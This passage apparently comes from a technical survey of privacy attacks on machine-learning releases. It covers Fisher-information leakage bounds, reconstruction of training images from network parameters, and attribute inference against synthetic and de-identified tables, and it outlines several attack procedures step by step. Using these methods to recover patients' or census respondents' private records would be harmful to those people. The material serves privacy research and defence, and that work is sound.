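The calculation above covers one attack. Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, propose a measure that limits a whole class of attacks on a noisy release. It starts from the Fisher information matrix, a standard tool in statistics. If p(θ′ | D) is the probability density of the published parameters θ′ when the data are D, the matrix is

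$$\mathcal{I}(D)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_D^2\log p(\theta'\mid D)\right].$$

The entries of the Fisher information matrix are large when a small change in the data would noticeably change the probabilities of the outputs. The release has a Fisher information loss of η if the matrix's largest singular value, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, is at most η². The part of the matrix for one record, or for one field of that record, gives its loss, assuming the attacker knows everything else.

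The Cramér-Rao bound, a theorem about how precise an estimate can be, turns η into a limit on reconstruction. An estimate is unbiased if it equals the true value on average over the noise, whatever the true value is. For any unbiased estimate ẑ of an unknown field,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat z)\ge\frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

An η of 10 means that no unbiased attacker can estimate the field with a standard deviation below 0.1.

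For a linear model with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ on each parameter, the loss for one record is η = ‖J‖/σ. The matrix J (the Jacobian) lists how far each parameter moves when each field of the record changes by a small amount, and ‖J‖ is its largest singular value. For least squares, J has two parts:

$$J_x=H^{-1}\left(e\,I-x\,\theta^\top\right),\qquad J_y=H^{-1}x.$$

H is the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over all records, including the target, and I is the identity matrix. J_x describes the effect of changing the features and contains the residual. J_y describes the effect of changing the label and contains neither the residual nor the label.

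In the four-patient example, the full Cramér-Rao bound on the weight, with the dose also unknown, matches the table's errors of 1.1, 0.04 and 0.21. Therefore, no unbiased attacker can beat simple division by more than the small errors in that approximation.

### A record on the line can still disclose its label

The patient with weight 5 and dose 0 left the parameters at zero, so the attacker could not estimate the weight. An attacker who already knew the weight could infer from those parameters that the dose was 0.

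Without noise, the attacker finds that Aθ − b is zero, concludes that the missing record's residual is zero, and reads the dose off the published line. With noise, the precision of the attacker's estimate depends on the record's leverage. Each extra unit of dose for a patient with weight 5 would move the intercept by 0.008 and the slope by 0.040. The published values are within about 0.001 of zero, so the dose must be close to 0, and the attacker can estimate it with a standard deviation of 0.025. For a patient with weight 0.5, an extra unit of dose would move the intercept by only 0.010 and the slope by 0.005, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.09.

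| Weight and dose | η for the whole record | Smallest error in dose, if the attacker knows the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 30 | 0.09 |
| 5 and 3 | 43 | 0.025 |
| 5 and 0 | 41 | 0.025 |

The patient on the line has a higher η than the patient whose weight the attacker recovered to within 0.04. All of the loss for the patient on the line concerns the dose. Reporting a single η per record would rank this patient as highly exposed without showing which field is at risk, so a separate η for each field is more informative. The patient's memorization score is 0, and it misses the exposure because the attacker compares the published model with the one that a different dose would have produced.

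Features can leak in a similar way. If the line had a slope of 0.5 and the record of a patient with weight 5 and dose 2.5 lay exactly on it, an attacker who knew the dose could solve for the weight. The term xθᵀ in J_x represents this leak, and it remains when the residual is zero, provided the model uses the feature.

Hannun and colleagues saw the pattern in a linear regression that separates handwritten 0s from 1s. Among 2,000 random images, those with a low η always had a low error, but those with a high η had errors of every size. A large error is therefore a good sign of exposure, but a list of the worst-fitted records leaves out many exposed ones. The images with the highest η were unusual, and those with the lowest were very typical 1s. The ranking depended on the model, as only 24 of the 100 most exposed digits under linear regression were also among the 100 most exposed under logistic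 regression.

### Attackers who make use of other knowledge

The Cramér-Rao bound applies only to unbiased attackers, and a sensible attacker is usually biased. For the first patient in the example, with weight 0.5 and dose 0.1, the bound gives an error in the weight of at least 1.1, but an attacker who ignores the model and always guesses 0 is off by only 0.5. The bound doesn't cover this attacker, because a constant guess is biased. For records with little signal, the bound can therefore greatly overstate the protection.

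Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, tested how well the bound predicts the error of real attacks. They trained a logistic regression on 12,665 images of the digits 0 and 1, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to its parameters, and ran Balle and colleagues' attack 10,000 times on each image. The attacker knew the label and all the other images. The bound for each image closely tracked the attack's average error, especially for the most exposed images. The attack recovered the images with the highest Fisher information almost perfectly and failed on those with the lowest. Some hard-to-reconstruct images had errors below their bound, which Guo and colleagues attribute to bias in the attack.

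With noise of 0.01, the model was still 99.95% accurate. A bound derived from differential privacy, which has to hold for the worst possible record, guaranteed a mean squared error of only about 0.02. The Fisher bounds were above 1 for every image, which is more than the error of any guess within the pixel range. They also varied widely between images, which a single worst-case figure cannot show.

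Later work replaces the assumption about bias with assumptions about what the attacker knows in advance. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) uses the van Trees inequality, a version of the Cramér-Rao bound that accounts for the attacker's prior knowledge and holds for any attacker. Bourne and Allison also cover every attacker, and express the error as a fraction of the error from the best blind guess. But their guarantee is an average over the population, so it cannot show that one patient is more exposed than another. The Fisher bound can show this for the attackers it covers.

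### Attribute inversion

Hannun and colleagues also tested whether η predicts the success of attacks on single fields. They used 4,819 records from the warfarin data, with 80% for training, and tried to infer each patient's variant of VKORC1, which has three values. Their informed attacker knew everything except that field. The attacker refitted the model with each variant and chose the one that gave parameters closest to those published. They also ran the attack of Fredrikson and colleagues, which needs only the model's predictions.

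Both attacks became less accurate as the hospital added more noise and η fell. Noise that lowered the average η to about 0.001 protected against both, with little loss in the accuracy of the predicted doses. The informed attack's accuracy followed η more closely than the prediction-based attack's, which tended to follow the model's error. This fits the earlier finding that the prediction-based attack relies mostly on the general link between genes and dose.

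They then sorted the patients into ten equal groups by the η of the hidden field. The informed attack was much more accurate on the group with the highest η than on the group with the lowest. The same was true for marital status in a census dataset with 30,162 training records.

Hannun and colleagues propose a way to reduce these differences, called iteratively reweighted Fisher information loss. The procedure trains the model, computes each record's η, reduces the influence of high-η records on the next round of training, and repeats. After two rounds, the attack's accuracy was much more even across the ten groups, and after ten rounds it was nearly the same in all of them.

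Evening out exposure across records had little effect on accuracy in the image experiments, but it did not always lower the average exposure, η. For logistic regression on photographs of planes and cars, average η fell from 0.32 to 0.25 and accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.1%. For linear regression on the same photographs, average η rose from 0.26 to 0.30 and accuracy rose from 79.8% to 80.7%. In the linear model, evening out exposure therefore protected unusual records more at the expense of typical ones.

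## Hard-to-fit examples in neural networks

An attacker who is missing two records cannot solve for them from a linear model, because the model has too few parameters. Neural networks often have more parameters than there are values in their training set. Several attacks use the extra parameters to reconstruct many training images at once, and they require no prior knowledge of any of them. They recover some images far better than others, and the best-recovered images tend to be those the network took longest to fit.

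### Parameters as a weighted sum

Linear regression with a penalty on large parameters gives parameters that are a sum of the training records, each multiplied by its dual weight. A neural network trained with the same penalty has the same structure. Let f(x) be the network's output for an image x, and let ∇f(x) list how much the output changes when each parameter changes slightly. At the minimum, the gradients of the errors and of the penalty cancel. For squared error (halved, to keep the formula clean), this gives

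$$\theta=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\nabla f(x_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{y_i-f(x_i)}{\lambda}.$$

The dual weight αᵢ is again the residual divided by λ. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim et al., 2023) derives the equation for general loss functions.

In a linear model, ∇f(x) is the record x itself. In a network, the gradient has an entry for every parameter and depends on the image in a complicated way, so the attacker cannot recover the image by simple division. Instead, the attacker starts from random images and random weights and adjusts both until the weighted sum of the gradients matches the published parameters.

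A network for 32 × 32 colour images with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each has about 4.1 million parameters. Five hundred such images contain 1.5 million pixel values, so the attacker has 4.1 million equations for 1.5 million unknown pixels and 500 unknown weights. This suggests that the images can be recovered but does not prove it, because the equations may have many solutions.

### An attack that uses the margin

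Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, were the first to recover a large part of a training set from a classifier's parameters alone. They trained their networks without a penalty, so they used a theorem about very long training to justify treating the parameters as a weighted sum of gradients.

Suppose a network sorts images into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the sign of the output is its answer. Once every training image is on the correct side, further training keeps reducing the error by making the parameters larger. Their overall size grows without limit, but their direction settles. Under some technical conditions, the direction satisfies the standard conditions for a solution to this problem:

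$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{for every training image } i.$$

In words, the network approaches the smallest parameters that still put every image at least a distance of 1 on the correct side. The conditions include

$$\theta=\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla f(x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_i=0\ \text{unless}\ y_i f(x_i)=1.$$

The training images with yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1 are "on the margin", and the network classifies them least confidently. If three images have yᵢf(xᵢ) values of 1, 1 and 3.5, the third has a weight of zero and contributes nothing to the sum. In this theory, the attack cannot reconstruct confidently classified images.

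The attacker minimizes the squared distance between θ and the weighted sum, plus a penalty for negative weights and a penalty for pixel values outside the valid range. The attacker doesn't know the number of training images, so they use at least twice as many candidates as there could be images and assign each of the two labels to half of them. Surplus candidates can end up with a weight of zero or as copies of other candidates.

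In a small test with 20 points on a circle, the attack recovered all 20, while model inversion recovered seven. Haim and colleagues then trained classifiers on 500 images to tell odd from even handwritten digits, or animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ran the attack 100 times with different settings and matched each training image to the most similar candidate. The good matches, those with a structural similarity above 0.4, were for images on the margin, as the theory predicts.

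Buzaglo and colleagues counted 40 good reconstructions out of 500 for a two-class network of this kind and 101 for a ten-class network. They suggest that the number rises because more images lie close to a boundary between two classes when there are more classes. They also trained networks to predict numerical labels, where there is no margin, using the penalty and three different measures of error. Under all three measures, images with a higher error after training were easier to reconstruct, which fits the formula for αᵢ above.

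The original attack needed favourable conditions. Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes through the data and started the first layer's parameters close to zero. With the penalty, the attack worked without this unusual start, and at some penalty strengths it recovered many more images than it had with the unusual start. The penalty is a standard way to prevent overfitting, but it can increase exposure to this attack.

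### An attack that uses the starting parameters

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, found the margin attack brittle. More than 70% of its reconstructions were poor, and choosing its settings required access to the training images. Their version works without special starting values or very long training, but the attacker must know the model's parameters before training. An attacker would know them if a hospital had fine-tuned a public model on its patients' data, or if the attacker had received an earlier version of the model in federated learning.

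The method relies on a property of very wide networks, meaning networks with many units in each layer. Each parameter moves so little during training that ∇f(x) hardly changes. With squared error, the total change in the parameters is then

$$\theta_{\text{final}}-\theta_{\text{start}}=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\nabla f(x_i).$$

The attack has five steps:

1. Subtract the starting parameters from the final ones.
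2. Create candidate images from random noise, twice as many as there are training images, and give each a random weight.
3. Compute ∇f for every candidate, multiply it by the candidate's weight, and add up the results.
4. Measure the squared distance between this sum and the change from step 1.
5. Adjust the candidate images and weights to reduce the distance, and return to step 3.

To score the result, Loo and colleagues paired the closest training image and candidate, removed both, and repeated until every training image had a partner. They tested networks with 256 to 4,096 units per layer on 20 to 500 images. Smaller training sets and wider networks gave better reconstructions. For a given width, quality collapsed beyond a certain number of images. A network with 1,024 units per layer, trained on 200 digits, allowed good reconstructions of about 80 of them. In a more realistic test, they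 fine-tuned a public image model on a few photographs per class. The attack recovered some of them, but with limited quality.

### Why slow-to-fit images have large weights

At every moment in training, each image pushes the parameters in the direction of its own ∇f(x), with a force proportional to its current residual. If ∇f(x) stays fixed, the pushes simply add up. Measuring time in units that absorb the learning rate, Loo and colleagues obtain

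$$\alpha_i=\int_0^\infty \big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big)\,dt,$$

where f_t is the network at time t. The dual weight is the image's residual summed over the whole of training. At the end, a large network has fitted every image and all the residuals are zero, so the final errors no longer distinguish the images. The weights still do, because an image that the network fitted slowly kept pushing for longer.

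Suppose a network initially outputs zero everywhere and trains on only two images, each with a gradient of length 1. The inner product of the gradients is 0.9 if the images are near copies and 0 if they are unrelated.

| The two images | Labels | Size of residual after one unit of time | Size of dual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copies | Same | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Unrelated | Any | 0.37 | 1 |
| Near copies | Opposite | 0.90 | 10 |

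A network fits near copies quickly when they have the same label, because fitting one also helps fit the others. When near copies have opposite labels, fitting one increases the error on the other, so the network fits them slowly and their weights are 19 times as large.

The weight also has an exact expression in terms of the other images. If ŷ is the prediction for image i from a network trained on all the others, then

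$$\alpha_i=\frac{y_i-\hat y}{r_i},$$

where rᵢ is the squared length of the part of ∇f(xᵢ) that the other images' gradients cannot reproduce. For the near copies with opposite labels, the other image predicts 0.9 for a label of −1. The error is −1.9, rᵢ is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the weight is −10. The weight is zero only if the other images already predict the label perfectly.

This formula resembles the one for leverage in a linear model. An image unlike any other has a large rᵢ, which reduces its weight, because the network can fit it without changing its outputs on other images. The largest weights go to images that resemble others but have a different label, such as a clear photograph of a cat labelled "dog". An isolated image with an unremarkable label can have a modest weight.

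A record's small weight can also be misleading if the record appears more than once. Two identical photographs with the same label each have a weight of 0.5 in this example, but their gradients are also identical, so the attacker sees the equivalent of one photograph with a weight of 1.

### How well the weights predict the errors

Loo and colleagues measured the correlation between the size of each image's dual weight and the image's reconstruction error. A correlation of −1 would mean that the error always falls as the weight grows, and 0 would mean no relation.

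| Training images | Units per layer | Correlation, digits | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 256 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| 100 | 512 | −0.75 | −0.47 |
| 200 | 1,448 | −0.69 | −0.44 |
| 500 | 4,096 | −0.70 | −0.54 |

All eight correlations are negative, so images with larger weights tend to be reconstructed better. But the correlations are far from −1, especially for photographs, so a hospital could not use the weights to tell exactly which of its records an attacker would recover. The weights also come from an infinitely wide network, which differs from the attacked networks.

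The argument from weights to errors assumes that all the gradients have roughly the same length. Each image contributes its weight multiplied by its gradient, so an image with a weight of 1 and a gradient of length 3 contributes as much as one with a weight of 3 and a gradient of length 1. The equal-length assumption is reasonable for images rescaled to a similar overall brightness and contrast. It is much less safe for patient records, where an extreme body weight or dose can make one record's gradient many times longer than another's.

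### When the network is wide enough to reveal every image

In the limit of infinite network width, hard-to-fit images are no longer easier to reconstruct. Loo and colleagues proved that if the attacker's sum exactly matches the change in the parameters, the candidates are the full set of training images. The proof assumes that all images have the same length as vectors and that no dual weight is exactly zero. In the limit, no two different collections of weighted images can produce the same sum, so an image with a weight of 0.001 is as recoverable as one with a weight of 10.

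When a linear model's parameters are known exactly, any nonzero residual reveals the whole record, so typical and unusual patients are equally exposed. Noise restores the difference between them. In a network of limited width, the mismatch between the real gradients and the idealized ones acts somewhat like noise, because the search can treat an image's small contribution as part of the mismatch and ignore it. Hard-to-fit images are therefore more exposed only when the network is too narrow to reveal everything.

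Two papers from 2026 estimate how wide a network must be to guarantee reconstruction of its training data. Both study random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that, above a certain width, every training image very probably has a reconstruction closer to it than the minimum distance required between any two training images. This sufficient width grows in proportion to 1/c⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, where c is the size of the smallest dual weight. Halving c while the other quantities stay the same multiplies the width by about 16. The easiest image to fit has the smallest dual weight, so it determines how wide the network has to be for this guarantee. Narrower networks may still reveal every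 image, since the theorem gives only a sufficient width.

The guarantee also holds at a smaller width if the images lie in a space with fewer dimensions than they have pixel values. A hundred colour photographs with 3,072 values each span at most 100 dimensions, which reduces the sufficient width by a factor of about 30. Tansley and colleagues estimate this smaller space from the change in the network's first layer. On synthetic data, this let the attack succeed with about half the width.

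Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) report in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* that a whole set of n images with d values each can be reconstructed once the model has many more than d × n parameters. They trained on 100 photographs of frogs and trucks, for which d × n is about 307,000. The reconstruction error fell only when the number of parameters reached this order of magnitude, and at ten times d × n all 100 reconstructions were visibly similar to the originals. Their main theorem assumes that the attacker knows the whole space spanned by the images' features, which a real attacker does not. The published parameters provide only one vector in that space, but this was enough in the experiments.

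### Why accurate learners memorize rare examples

If exposure depends on fitting unusual examples, a developer could try to avoid fitting them. Feldman's long-tail argument explains why this costs accuracy. It has four premises:

1. Many of the subpopulations within a class are rare, so a training set contains many examples that are the only one from theirs.
2. The learner cannot predict the label of such an example from the other subpopulations.
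3. A single example does not show whether its subpopulation will appear again.
4. The subpopulations that appear exactly once in training together make up a noticeable share of future examples.

Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 training photographs are each the only one of their kind, and each kind makes up on average 1 in 100,000 future photographs, or 10% in total. If a learner that ignores single examples gets 80% of these future photographs wrong, and one that fits them gets 30% wrong, then ignoring them adds 5 percentage points to the overall error. If the learner also cannot tell which single examples will be useful, the most accurate strategy is to fit them all, including mislabelled photographs and ones that will never be relevant again.

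The first two premises are the easiest to dispute. If a class has only a few common subpopulations, fitting single examples gains little. The second premise can fail when a model has learned good general features from a large public dataset, because it may then correctly label a rare example it was not trained on. The argument is strongest for varied data and models trained from scratch.

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with their memorization scores. When they removed the highly memorized images and retrained, accuracy on new images fell more than when they removed the same number at random. They also found pairs in which one memorized training image greatly changed the network's answer on one test image, and the two images often looked very similar. The argument predicts such pairs when a rare subpopulation has one example in the training set and one in the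 test set.

Loo and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Removing the most easily reconstructed images from a set of 900 photographs harmed accuracy less than removing random ones. Dataset size may explain the difference. A network trained on 900 photographs in ten classes still lacks examples of common subpopulations, so it learns more from a typical image than from an odd one. With 50,000 photographs, it has already learned the common cases, and further gains come from rare ones. Loo and colleagues note that whether to remove easy or hard examples depends on the size of the dataset.

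### Memorizing a label and storing an input

Feldman's argument and his memorization score both concern labels, and a network can memorize the label "dog" for a photograph of a cat without making it possible to reconstruct the photograph. Iurada and colleagues' model could fit all 100 labels once it had about 100 parameters, but reconstructing the photographs took thousands of times as many. Haim and colleagues' networks classified all 500 training images correctly, but the attack recovered only a small part of them.

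In some settings, a model cannot be accurate without revealing its training inputs. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, let the attacker design the data distribution. The attacker draws a large set of candidate records, and the training set is a random sample from them. The attacker then runs a membership test on every candidate and keeps the ones that pass. With 100 training records and an allowed failure probability of around 1%, the attacker draws a million candidates. If the test wrongly accepts each non-member with a probability of one in 100 million, it accepts 0.01 non-members on average, so nearly every candidate that passes is a training record.

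Levi and Dagan applied this to a class of convex problems, which have no misleading local minima. They proved that for any learner that is accurate on every distribution, there is some distribution for which an attacker can efficiently recover a constant fraction of the training set. Because the attacker chooses the distribution, this is a worst-case result and does not show that ordinary medical or photographic data are equally exposed. The records in the construction are all about equally likely, so the ones the attacker recovers need not be outliers, and this leakage differs from the long-tail kind.

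Some systems disclose training inputs directly. To explain a decision, a service may show the user the training records that influenced it most. The influence of a record z on a decision about x₀ is the increase in the error at x₀ when the model trains without z. Computing it exactly would require retraining for every record, so services can use the approximation

$$\text{influence of }z\text{ on }x_0\approx \nabla L(x_0)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

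where L is the error on one record and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can ask for explanations of many chosen inputs and collect the records that come back. In their experiments, this revealed a significant part of the training set, and minorities and unusual cases were more exposed than majority groups.

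The formula suggests a reason. A record that the model fits almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero, so it has little influence and rarely appears in an explanation. A badly fitted record has a large gradient and can appear in many explanations. Because the attacker receives either an exact copy of a record or nothing, the natural measure of this attack is the fraction of each group that it reveals, and the average distance between guesses and true records would add little.

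### Batch normalization and the speed of fitting

Batch normalization helps networks fit wrong labels, and Doan and colleagues also analyzed why. For each internal signal, the layer subtracts the average over the current batch of images, divides by the batch's standard deviation σ, and multiplies by a learned number γ. They compared one training step with and without the layer, for an outlier in a batch whose other images the network already classifies well. With batch normalization, the outlier's margin, its distance on the correct side, grows faster by a factor of

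$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2\kappa^2,$$

where κ² corrects for the outlier's own effect on the batch's average and spread. In a batch of 256, an outlier that lies five standard deviations from the average accounts for only 10% of the variance, so the ordinary images largely determine σ. The images that the network has not yet fitted determine how γ changes. While outliers remain unfitted, γ rises and σ barely moves, which speeds up the fitting of outliers even more. If γ/σ reaches 1.5 and κ² is about 0.8, the outlier's margin grows 1.8 times as fast as it would without the layer.

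Doan and colleagues ran a strong membership inference attack on three network designs. The attack scored about 3 to 5 percentage points higher on a standard summary measure against the versions with batch normalization. They also added a term to the training objective that discourages large values of γ/σ. With this term, accuracy on the deliberately mislabelled images fell from 100% to almost zero, while the network still classified nearly all the correctly labelled images correctly.

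These results concern membership and do not carry over directly to reconstruction. Faster fitting reduces an image's summed residual, and so its dual weight. But batch normalization also makes the image's gradient larger, which increases its contribution per unit of weight. Determining which effect is stronger would require running a reconstruction attack on networks with and without batch normalization.

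### The privacy onion effect

To test a possible defence, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues removed the training examples most vulnerable to membership inference and retrained the model (*The Privacy Onion Effect*, 2022). Other examples that had been safe then became vulnerable.

Loo and colleagues repeated the experiment with reconstruction. They trained a network on 900 photographs from CIFAR-10, attacked it, removed the 20 best-reconstructed photographs, and trained a new network on the remaining 880. They continued until 20 photographs remained. They reduced the units per layer from 1,650 to 245, in proportion to the square root of the number of photographs, so that the attack could never recover the whole set. After each removal, new photographs became recoverable, and the reconstructions got better as the set shrank.

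The formula for the dual weight explains why this can happen. In the two-image example, an image whose partner is a near copy with the same label has a weight of 0.53. If the hospital removes the partner, nothing else predicts the image's label, and its weight rises to 1. An image's exposure therefore depends partly on the other images in the dataset.

The reconstructions may also have improved because the number of unknown pixels fell faster than the number of network parameters as photographs were removed. The first network had about 3 parameters for each pixel value in its training set, and the last had about 13. By Iurada and colleagues' threshold, that alone would make reconstruction easier. The experiment shows that removing exposed images does not make the rest safe, but it cannot separate the effect of losing similar neighbours from the effect of having more parameters per pixel.

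### Different training sets, same parameters

Haim and colleagues could not explain why their search ended at real training images, since nothing guaranteed a unique solution. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that, for two-layer networks, infinitely many other training sets satisfy the same conditions.

The construction relies on each unit in these networks being either active or inactive for a given image. As long as no unit switches, ∇f(x) changes linearly with x. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, 0.4 and 0.6, and a weight of 2. Two images with a weight of 1 each, one with pixels 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with pixels 0.5 and 0.5, can replace it. If no unit switches, the weighted sum stays the same, so the attacker cannot tell from the parameters which set is real. Conversely, a single blend can replace two real images that have the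 same label and the same active units.

The two replacement images can even be arbitrarily far from the original. If every training photograph is black in one corner, the trained units do not respond to that corner, so changing it switches no unit on or off. The attacker could then find a pair of images with corner values of +1,000 and −1,000 and a perfect score. Prior knowledge, such as the fixed range of pixel values, rules out this answer, and Haim and colleagues had built that range into their search.

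Refael and colleagues tested how much reconstruction depends on the attacker's prior knowledge of the training data. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin and started the search at various other distances. Every run matched the network's parameters about equally well, but the further the starting distance was from 1, the further the reconstructions were from the real points. They then shifted the pixel values of CIFAR photographs by an amount unknown to the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed only vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 the attack failed entirely. They propose a secret shift as a defence, but an attacker might be able to work out the shift from the model.

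Their analysis also shows that the closer a network comes to satisfying the margin conditions, the further apart the replacement images can be. This seems to conflict with the finding of Haim and colleagues that longer training improved reconstruction. But Haim and colleagues restricted the pixel range, which rules out the distant alternatives, and Refael and colleagues did not.

False reconstructions can also look convincing. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, showed that in linear networks and networks with one hidden layer, a search from random starting images can produce pictures that resemble valid training images but were never in the training set. Researchers score an attack by comparing its output with the true training images, but the attacker cannot tell the real reconstructions from the false ones. A count such as 40 good reconstructions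 out of 500 therefore measures how much of the training set appears among the candidates, and an attacker holding 1,000 candidates from one run would still not know which 40 were real.

The proofs that wide networks reveal all their training images avoid the problem of replacement images by assuming that every image lies at the same known distance from the origin. Splitting an image along a line always moves at least one of the two new images off that distance. Replacements also have to stay closer to the original in a wider network, because it has more units and a smaller change to the image is enough to switch one of them. The ambiguity is therefore small for an attacker who knows the scale of the data and has a very wide network. If the network is narrow and the attacker knows little about the data, even a perfect match to the parameters is weak evidence that a reconstructed image is real.

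## Synthetic and de-identified tables: who is exposed depends on the method

The attackers in the last two sections had a model's parameters, but many hospitals and statistical agencies publish only a table. Some tables are de-identified, meaning they contain real rows with the riskiest parts removed or altered. Others contain only synthetic rows. An attacker who knows a few facts about a person can use either type to guess the rest. Whether unusual people are easier targets depends mostly on how the publisher made the table.

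### Filling in the hidden fields

Suppose a hospital publishes a synthetic version of its warfarin table. An attacker knows Anna's age, height and weight, but not her genotype or dose. The attack has three steps:

1. Treat the published table as training data, and fit a model that predicts genotype from age, height and weight.
2. Give the model Anna's age, height and weight, and note the genotype it predicts.
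3. Do the same for dose and any other hidden field.

Golob and colleagues ran fourteen attacks of this general type against thirteen ways of making the table. Their main test used 10,000 rows of Adult, a US census extract with 15 fields. The attacker knew six of them: age, sex, race, education, marital status and native country. On the rarity-weighted score, always guessing the most common value scored 10.5. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, scored between 16.0 and 52.3 depending on how the publisher made the table. The choice of attack mattered much less. Across the main set of releases, the random forest averaged 26.5, and the strongest attack, which also uses the links between hidden fields, averaged 28.2.

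The number of records also matters, but whether more records raise or lower exposure depends on the method. Golob and colleagues enlarged a health survey from 1,000 to 100,000 rows. Against cell suppression, which deletes rows with rare combinations of values, the random forest's score rose from 58.6 to 87.1 because fewer combinations were rare enough to delete. Against a diffusion model, a neural network that generates synthetic rows, the score fell from 75.1 to 47.7 because each person had less influence on the network. Always guessing the most common value scored about 42 at both sizes.

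### Outliers and subgroups under each method

Golob and colleagues then compared typical people with outliers, the 10% whom an Isolation Forest isolates most easily using the six known fields. The outlier ratio is the attack's mean score on outliers divided by its mean score on the other 90%. The table shows the random forest's results. Its rarity-weighted scores are calculated separately for each person, so they are not comparable with the numbers above.

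| | Cell suppression | Diffusion model (TabDDPM) | Synthpop | MST, ε = 1 | MST, ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier ratio | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Mean score, everyone | 33.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| White (85.3%) | 29.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Black (9.9%) | 61.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Asian-Pacific Islander (3.1%) | 52.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native (1.1%) | 4.1 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
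| Other (0.7%) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Cell suppression deletes every row whose combination of key fields (here age, type of employer, education, sex, race and native country) occurs fewer than five times, and publishes the other rows unchanged. The attacker can therefore look up a target's known fields in the published rows and read off the remaining fields. American Indian and Alaska Native people scored only 4.1 because the method had deleted most of their rows.

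Black people scored 61.0 under the same method, twice as much as White people. The likely reason is the number of lookalikes. If five surviving rows match a target on the key fields, a non-key field such as marital status may narrow them down to one. If sixty rows match, many will still fit after that step, and the attacker has to guess among them. The most exposed people are therefore unusual, but not unusual enough for the method to delete them. Golob and colleagues conclude that suppression endangers common people, while diffusion endangers rare ones. Their figures support a narrower claim, since suppression protected the smallest groups but still had an outlier ratio of 2.3.

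TabDDPM, the diffusion model, adds noise to real records step by step and trains a network to reverse each step. It then generates new records from pure noise. American Indian and Alaska Native people scored seven times as high as White people. Golob and colleagues explain that few synthetic rows share a minority profile, so each one points to a single real person. Rows with a common profile reflect hundreds of people, so the attacker learns only what is typical of them.

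Synthpop builds a synthetic table one column at a time. For each column, a decision tree finds real people who resemble the row so far, and Synthpop draws a value from that group. One synthetic row's occupation and working hours can therefore come from two different people. This mixing may explain Synthpop's ratio of 1.0, though its mean score was slightly higher than the diffusion model's.

MST, a differentially private method, counts how often pairs of values occur together, adds noise to the counts, and generates rows that fit them. One person changes any count by only one, and at ε = 1 the noise hides that change. Raising ε weakens the privacy guarantee, but further increases eventually help attackers less. Across six differentially private methods, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 added between 5.7 and 11.4 points to the average score of three attacks on the Adult dataset. Raising it from 10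 to 1,000 added at most 3.4 points, because a method that keeps only certain statistics limits what an attacker can learn.

### Checking the outlier ratio

MST's ratio of 1.0 is weak evidence that a successful attack would affect everyone equally, because this attack failed on nearly everybody. Its mean score against MST at ε = 1 was 0.25, while always guessing the most common value scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

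Golob and colleagues advise readers to ignore ratios based on near-zero scores and highlight those with a mean score of at least 1.6. The diffusion model's ratio of 3.4 comes from a mean of 1.4, just below that threshold. In a second table, the same attack on the same type of release has a mean of 1.7 and a ratio of 2.6. A nearest-neighbour attack gave a ratio of 2.9, and the strongest attack gave 2.6. Outliers were more exposed under diffusion in all these comparisons, but "roughly three times" is a safer description than 3.4.

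The rarity weighting also lets one field dominate a person's score. Adult includes a census sampling weight with 8,477 different values. If a sampling weight occurs only once in 10,000 rows, a correct guess earns 10,000 points, while a correct guess of an income bracket that a quarter of people share earns 4. An attacker who misses the sampling weight could recover nearly everything else about a person and still score close to zero.

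The published figures fit this explanation. Under cell suppression, a mean of 33.1 and a ratio of 2.3 imply scores of about 67 for outliers and 29 for everyone else. That gap is 38 points, compared with 36 for the sampling weight alone. Under diffusion, the implied scores are 3.8 and 1.1, a gap of 2.7 points, compared with 2 for the sampling weight. The headline ratio therefore seems to reflect mainly how often the attacker recovered the sampling weight in each group, and the weight is not very sensitive in itself.

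Results for individual fields are more informative. They are averages over four attacks, and a positive number means the attacks did better on outliers.

| Field | Gap under cell suppression, in points | Gap under diffusion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | +22 | +21 |
| Hours worked per week | +22 | +18 |
| Income bracket | +11 | +11 |
| Type of employer | +7 | +6 |
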